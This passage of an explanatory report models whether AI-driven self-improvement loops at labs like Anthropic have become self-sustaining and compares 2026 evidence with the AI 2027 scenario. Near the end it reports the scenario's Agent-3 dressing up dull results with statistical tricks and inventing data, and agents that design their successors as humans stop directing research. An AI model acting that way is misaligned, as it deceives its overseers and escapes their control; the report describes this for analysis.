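| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 51.6 | 259.6 |

With a gain of 0.5, each round adds less than the last, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 units, which is double the effect of the new staff alone. With a gain of 1.2, each round adds more than the last, even though the lab hires nobody after the start.

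If a lab keeps adding staff and chips every year, a loop with a gain of 0.5 will, in the long run, make its algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without the feedback. From outside, such a lab could look much like the one METR describes. But if it stopped adding resources, the lab with a gain of 0.5 would slow down, whereas a lab with a gain of 1.2 would continue to accelerate.

### Losses and delays

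Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by another route. His "reproduction number" works like the one for an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. A fraction χ (between 0 and 1) of this potential gain survives testing, review, training and deployment. The frontier's "hardness", σ, is the rate at which research becomes less productive as capability advances. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

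Say *a* is 3 and σ is 2. If a third of the potential gain gets through, R is 0.5. If the lab improves its testing and review so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2, even though its models are no better. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't require any particular level of intelligence.

Fast progress does not prove that a lab has crossed the threshold either. In Burtsev's simplest model, adding staff and chips speeds up both the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas by the same factor. A lab can therefore progress very fast with R below 1, or have R slightly above 1 while its progress looks good but ordinary.

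The length of a development cycle limits how fast the loop can run. If each cycle takes six months and R is 1.2, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the lab spends on research. To double it sooner, the lab has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

Ord argues that earlier models neglected this delay, which he calls the generation time. Solomonoff discussed hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. This is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity grows from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal steps of time, but never becomes infinite.

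A loop can also cross the threshold and fall back. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 as more of AI's work gets through the pipeline, and then drops below 1 as ideas run out. Even with this brief, weak episode, the simulated system reaches human-level general AI after 13 years, compared with 24 without any feedback. These figures are not forecasts, because no data exist to set the model's main values.

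Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI helps with only part of the work. If a kernel already runs at half its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI could improve kernels very quickly for a while, as AlphaEvolve did, but would then have little left to improve. The loop would fade unless AI also sped up the discovery of new architectures or other methods with more room for gains.

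### How strong is the loop now?

With *r* at 1 and *k* at 6.5, the loop becomes self-sustaining when *e* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the preview of Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period, and for the end they use the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. This gives an increase of ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The gain is then about 0.56, close to the fading example in the table.

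The 9% is more likely too high than too low as an average for the period. Staff probably overestimated their speedup. Even a true fourfold speedup would have multiplied research effort by only 2.1 under Greenblatt's formula, which raises labor to the power 0.55. That would make *e* about 5% and the gain about 0.3.

An average can also hide a recent rise. If all the fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, *e* would now be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think *e* is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

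The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, instead of threefold. Using the tenfold estimate would roughly double *r* and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at the same 9%. On the other hand, research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

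Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They list many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of the evidence overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid one. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more skeptical and says the loops would need to be five to ten times stronger. If he means the same threshold, the gain is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the effect of outside resources, whereas a gain of 0.56 would more than double that effect. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, Naam's range would be right if AI had multiplied total research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, which isn't far from the lower of Kwa's estimates for Anthropic. Naam could therefore be right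 even if AI helps researchers, as long as the gain in research is far below the staff's fourfold figure.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others wrote in a September 2026 paper that a turning point may be near. This is consistent with the finding that the loop is still too weak, because the gain could rise from 0.56 to above 1 within a few model generations if each generation helped research much more than the last. If Naam is right, that rise would probably take much longer.

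Forecasts also differ, partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Such a system could exist without the faster growth, for example if it cost as much to run as the researchers it replaced.

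### Can AI labor replace computing power?

A lab can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but the copies also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other preliminary training. If more labor can make up for a lack of experiments, a lab could speed up greatly with the chips it has; otherwise, the added AI researchers will mostly wait for chips to run their experiments.

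The disagreement is mainly about the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute, or how easily one can replace the other. Suppose research effort depends equally on both, and AI multiplies labor by ten while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |

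At an elasticity of 1, every tenfold increase in labor multiplies effort by 3.2, so the loop doesn't weaken as it runs. At 0.5, effort can never more than double. The loop could begin with a gain above 1, but *e* would soon fall toward zero, ending the acceleration.

Those who expect labor to replace compute can point out that good researchers need fewer experiments. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

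The main objection is that small experiments may not show what works at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress in pre-training was about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Many improvements apparently help only when a lab has a lot of training compute. In the most extreme version of this objection, capability is limited by whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or training compute, so even a much better algorithm would add little until the lab had the chips to use it.

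The same finding could have a different cause. Labs expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find methods suited to the chips they had, and past data can't show how well that would work.

One attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute was inconclusive, so Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for experiments. A lab could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using extra AI agents in place of the extra researchers. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

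The supply of compute can also grow. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to build even better models. This economic loop could accelerate AI progress even if every new AI researcher needed more compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one inside the lab. It also depends on power supplies, investors and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

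### Four tests for a loop

Nobody can yet measure the gain directly, but four questions help distinguish a self-sustaining loop from a good tool. The table applies them to AI-tuned code, agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, and whole labs.

| Question | AI-tuned code | Self-editing agents | Whole labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would progress slow without the AI? | Yes, for that code | Yes, in control runs | Probably, but untested |
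| Does each generation add more help than the last? | No data | Unclear | No direct measurement |
| Does the acceleration last with compute and staff fixed? | No data | Not so far | Untestable while both grow |
| Does it run without human direction? | Only the search | Only toward a set score | No |

A compiler would pass the withdrawal test, so passing it shows only that the AI contributes. The test still matters because an AI that contributes nothing can't be part of a loop. Sunehag's definition of "positive recursive gain" requires this contribution as well as a gain in ability. The old system must have helped produce the new one, meaning that changing the old system would have changed its successor, and the new system must be better than the old one at making further improvements.

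The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, in which the starting agent made every edit, is a small test of what happens when the improved agents' help is withdrawn. For a whole lab, the evidence is METR's judgment about Anthropic, because testing this directly would require staff willing to work without AI.

Testing whether each generation helps more than the last would be easier. A lab could give a new model to a random half of its teams while the rest kept the previous one for a few months, so nobody would have to give up AI. If the two models were one ECI point apart, a 15% difference in research output would put the lab near the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether *e* was rising. No lab has published such a trial. The hard parts are measuring research output and keeping teams from sharing what they find using the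 newer model.

Labs have published weaker evidence. Anthropic's test on training code shows that newer models do one research task much better, but it doesn't measure how much more research the company gets done. In the AIDE² ignition test, the improved agent was no better than the human-designed agent at producing a final agent. The hyperagents became better at improving other agents, but only compared with a very simple starting point.

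Sunehag adds that researchers should count human work and machine work separately. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 10,000 hours of computing, and a comparable one in the next generation takes 500 hours of their time and 100,000 hours of computing. If people were the bottleneck, the second improvement could take half as long, but it would need ten times as much computing. The lab could keep speeding up this way only as long as it could add chips.

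The third question follows most directly from the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, and frontier labs are far from the conditions it requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more spending on it and 3-fold from better algorithms, then rounding down. If hardware stopped improving and spending on it stopped growing, only the threefold growth from algorithms would remain, and even that would probably slow because it has depended on a growing research effort.

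Labs are unlikely to stop adding staff and chips to answer a scientific question, but statisticians could estimate how much of the acceleration came from growth in these inputs. METR did part of this when it ruled out training compute as the cause at Anthropic. A full estimate would need each input's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend running AI for their own research, and they ask labs to publish it. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces.

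Experiments with self-editing agents come closer to holding resources fixed, since each proposal has a set budget. In AIDE², the later gains were smaller. This is weak evidence about a frontier lab, because the agents worked with frozen models and a lab can train new ones.

Whether a loop runs without human direction is a separate question from whether it accelerates. The first determines whether a lab has reached RSI in Anthropic's strict sense, and Anthropic warns that people might find autonomous systems harder to control. But a loop could become self-sustaining while people still took part in it. In Burtsev's model, a lab can realize most of AI's potential gain even with many people involved, as long as they check and use its work efficiently. It would realize much less with an autonomous system whose results mostly failed evaluation. Full automation could also end in a slowdown if ideas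 became harder to find faster than the automated researchers improved.

Self-editing agents have run for many rounds without human edits, but people chose what to improve and how to score it. People at the labs still set the research priorities.

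## How does the evidence compare with the agents predicted in AI 2027?

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which people gradually stop directing AI research. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through five generations of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. The scenario gives dates for all five generations and numbers for most, so readers can compare it with what the labs have reported since.

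Evidence through 2026 can test only the early part of AI 2027, because the scenario's most distinctive claims concern 2027 and later. For 2025 and 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI's effect on AI research starts to change those trends in 2027, and the team thinks progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than described.

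### The five agents

The main number for each agent is its progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for everything that slows research, including the wait for experiments, but excludes progress from more computing power.

| Agent | Date | Copies | Speed | What people still do | Progress multiplier |
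|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | – | – | Manage it carefully, like a "scatterbrained employee" | 1.5, rising to 2 by January 2027 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | "Thousands" | – | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times human | Manage the agents and supply research taste | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50 times human | Barely follow the research | About 50 |
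| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | About 200 times human by early 2028 | Approve high-level decisions | – |

A dash means that the narrative gives no figure. Some of the figures are not fully consistent, so the copy counts are best read as illustrations of scale. In the main text, Agent-3's 200,000 copies equal 50,000 of the best human coders, or four copies per coder. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a ratio of roughly eight copies per coder, which would make 200,000 copies equal to only 25,000 coders. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies in September, but half a million in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which begins only a month later.

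A high multiplier also doesn't guarantee that the loop will keep going. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year, and would reach its limits after another five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but research would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

### METR's doubling in the scenario's terms

METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate covers all progress, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the last column of the table. *AI 2027* assumes that better algorithms normally supply about half of AI progress and that growth in compute supplies the rest. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use imply nearly the same share for algorithms, about 45%.

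Let *h* be the share of progress that algorithms normally supply, and let *T* be the total pace now, with the old pace set at 1. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so suppose that compute still contributes 1 − *h*. Algorithms must then be improving

*A* = 1 + (*T* − 1)/*h*

times as fast as before. With *T* = 2 and *h* = 0.5, *A* is 3, which is Agent-2's multiplier.

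However, this 3 includes every cause of the speedup, while the scenario compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of the rise from 1 to 3, the share that METR guesses for the acceleration as a whole, algorithms would be improving at 1.4 times the old pace without it. The multiplier is then 3/1.4, or about 2.1, close to the 2 that the scenario gives to the latest version of Agent-1. (If AI was already making algorithmic research 5% faster in METR's baseline period, the answer is 2.25.)

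The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions, for a total pace of 2.

| Algorithms' normal share of progress | Algorithmic pace needed | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the rise | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Half | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

AI's share of the credit matters more than algorithms' share of progress, but there is less evidence for it. METR's uncertainty about the total matters just as much, since METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Under the central assumptions, those totals give multipliers of 1.4 and 2.8, from slightly below the first Agent-1's to nearly Agent-2's.

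Kokotajlo and Lifland use a rougher conversion in their note, equating a fourfold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress with a "roughly 2x" increase overall, whereas the half-and-half assumption gives 2.5. Halving the multiplier works well enough for large values but badly for small ones. It would turn Agent-1's 1.5 into 0.75, meaning that AI had slowed OpenBrain down. Doubling METR's estimate to reverse the conversion would give a multiplier of 4, which would imply that Anthropic had reached Agent-3's level five months early.

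Even 2.1 may make the evidence look closer to the scenario than it is. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, but the scenario's definition of algorithmic progress also includes new paradigms, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. A lab could double its pace on tasks that a program can grade and still not find new paradigms any sooner.

### 30,000 agents and 200,000 copies

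Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026. That is 15% of the number AI 2027 gives for Agent-3's workforce, but the two numbers count different things.

Anthropic's figure is a count of agents, some of them probably waiting for a person, and it doesn't indicate how much each one gets done. The scenario's 200,000 copies come with a stated output. Four of them together do the work of one of the best human coders, at 30 times the speed. Agent-3 is therefore worth

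(200,000/4) × 30 = 1.5 million

top coders working at ordinary speed, or 750,000 if each coder takes eight copies. To match 1.5 million, each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have to do the work of 50 top coders.

The staff polls give an upper limit on what the agents contribute. Suppose AI made all 5,300 employees, including those in sales, 12 times as productive, the average that The Indian Express reports for users of the best internal model. AI would then be adding the work of 58,300 people, or about 4% of Agent-3's 1.5 million, and the real share is probably much smaller.

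Running more agents also can't always make up for lower speed. Say a project has 30 steps, each of which takes a person one day and depends on the step before. One agent working at 30 times human speed finishes in a day, but thirty agents working at human speed still need 30 days because only one can work at a time. Models write code much faster than people, but a research project also includes waiting for experiments and staff decisions.

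In AI 2027, the number of copies isn't a good guide to progress. A huge number of Agent-3 copies speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold in March 2027, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. By June, OpenBrain has only 25% more copies, but its progress multiplier is 2.5 times as high, after training Agent-3 in research taste and in coordinating large projects. If that is right, Anthropic could raise its own multiplier a great deal without running many more agents, and running ten times as many might not help much.

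### Autonomy, judgment and secrecy

On other measures, the systems of late 2026 look like a mixture of Agent-1 and Agent-2.

AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as very quick at well-specified coding problems but bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating an unfamiliar video game. The agents of 2026 were already more capable than this in research, where they ran projects lasting days. The way people work with them also resembles the scenario's January 2027, when every researcher manages a team of AIs.

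In AI 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split when their agents did all the engineering for two papers that experts then rejected. It is harder to say whether today's models have reached the 25th percentile, because none of the taste tests ranks them against a lab's own scientists.

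| Measure | Reported by late 2026 | Closest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier | About 2.1, converted from METR's estimate | Late Agent-1 |
| Agents at once | About 30,000 at Anthropic | Agent-2, very loosely |
| Autonomy | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D and does none of it end to end | Between Agent-1 and Agent-2 |
| Research engineering | Projects lasting several days | Close to Agent-2 |
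| Research taste | Weak on questions without a score | Agent-2 at best |
| Research priorities | People set them | Agent-1 or Agent-2 |

Time horizons suggest that the scenario was too fast. *AI 2027* said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI systems could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. To reach even one working year of 2,000 hours by March 2027, the horizon would have to double about 12 times in 15 months, or once every five or six weeks. *AI 2027* gave the trend since 2024 as one doubling every four months. At that rate, starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach only about six hours by March 2027, though later models have longer horizons than Opus 4.5. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say they are very unsure what horizon a superhuman coder would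 need.

The scenario was more accurate about secrecy. In it, public understanding of what AI can do falls further and further behind because OpenBrain's models are best at AI R&D. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, makes much the same point about AI companies' unreleased models.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to a few hundred people. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR access and allowed it to publish its conclusions, though with heavy redactions.

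### Ahead of the scenario or behind it?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, first estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. It later raised its estimate to about 75%, and then gave a range of 70% to 90%.

These grades can be roughly converted into dates. In the scenario, Agent-3 arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. At 90%, it would arrive around the beginning of June 2027. These estimates assume that the same percentage applies throughout, but each agent in the scenario speeds up work on the next, so a slow start would also delay the later acceleration.

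Zvi draws the opposite conclusion from METR's findings and puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The central conversion, a multiplier of 2.1 in October 2026, gives his view some support. It would be about three months early, since the scenario has OpenBrain reaching 2 by January 2027. At the low end of METR's range, the converted multiplier is 1.4, which OpenBrain had already passed by early 2026. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with reality being a few months ahead of the scenario or more than half a year behind it.

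Both readings can be right, because the grades measure how fast AI improved and the multiplier measures how much it helps a lab. AI could be less capable than AI 2027 predicted and still help researchers more than predicted. That is plausible, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues had to guess how much AI of a given ability would speed up a lab.

The lowest grade also covers an earlier period, 2025, whereas METR estimated Anthropic's pace in October 2026. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months from April through December 2025 would cover just under six months of the scenario, leaving AI progress about three months behind. To catch up by the end of 2026, AI would have had to progress at about 126% of the predicted pace all year. A lab could therefore be moving faster than the scenario in October and still be behind it.

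METR also studied only one company. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4, which converts to a multiplier of about 1.6. AI 2027 is about the leading company, though, so an industry-wide figure isn't quite the right comparison either. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look too large.

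Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* is still very fast. The scenario shows the year its writers considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that Agent-3 reaches, was 2030. In July 2025, the team said that revisions to its model had moved its median another 1.5 years later.

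At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, the same milestone would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Progress could therefore be behind the scenario but still well ahead of what Lifland expected when he helped write it.

Some people extrapolate directly from the labs' recent figures. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who calculates that if Anthropic's internal trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In AI 2027, an AI that can do all AI research better than people arrives only a few months earlier, in August 2027. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

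Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation index is naive because the index is still a prototype, and because leading a task under human supervision is much easier than handling it end to end. The last tasks to automate may also be the hardest, in which case the index would level off before reaching full automation.

### What has no public counterpart

In the scenario, Agent-3 runs most of OpenBrain's research by June 2027. It operates like a company of AIs, with its own divisions and managers. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, and some get in the way by micromanaging. If all the people left, research would slow by only half.

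No lab has reported anything like this. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's research would slow if its people left. Since people still choose what to work on and approve the results, most of the research would presumably soon stop or lose direction.

The public evidence also doesn't show a model designed mainly by its predecessor. In the scenario's race ending, Agent-4 comes to understand its own inner workings and uses that knowledge to build Agent-5, with many of the weights rewritten as readable code. Real models have contributed to their successors in much narrower ways. Early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped debug its training run, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that improved the behavior of an early version of Opus 4.8. In both cases, people chose the problem, and the AI did not create the new model's basic design.

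The scenario's path to self-directed research depends on a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain gives a model far more computing power than usual, for example by letting it think longer or running many copies, and keeps only the best results. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to produce results of that quality faster and with less computing power. The new model can then go through the same two steps.

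Early versions of this method have worked for years in games, math and coding, where a program can identify the best results. In the scenario, the models of early 2027 have become good enough at evaluating less clear-cut work for the method to spread to many more tasks. OpenBrain also gives teams of a thousand copies a few hundred GPUs and some research challenges, and scores them on how impressive their progress is.

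Public evidence for this step is weak. The automated reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was a fairly good judge, but its criticism didn't lead the agents to do better research. Rewarding impressive results is also risky. In the scenario, Agent-3 sometimes uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it even invents data.

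The scenario's predictions for 2027 will be a harder test than anything in 2026. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and compute grows at its usual rate, Agent-3's multiplier of 4 in March 2027 implies a total pace of 2.5 times normal, and its multiplier of 10 by June implies about 5.5 times. METR's estimate for October 2026 is 2 times normal.
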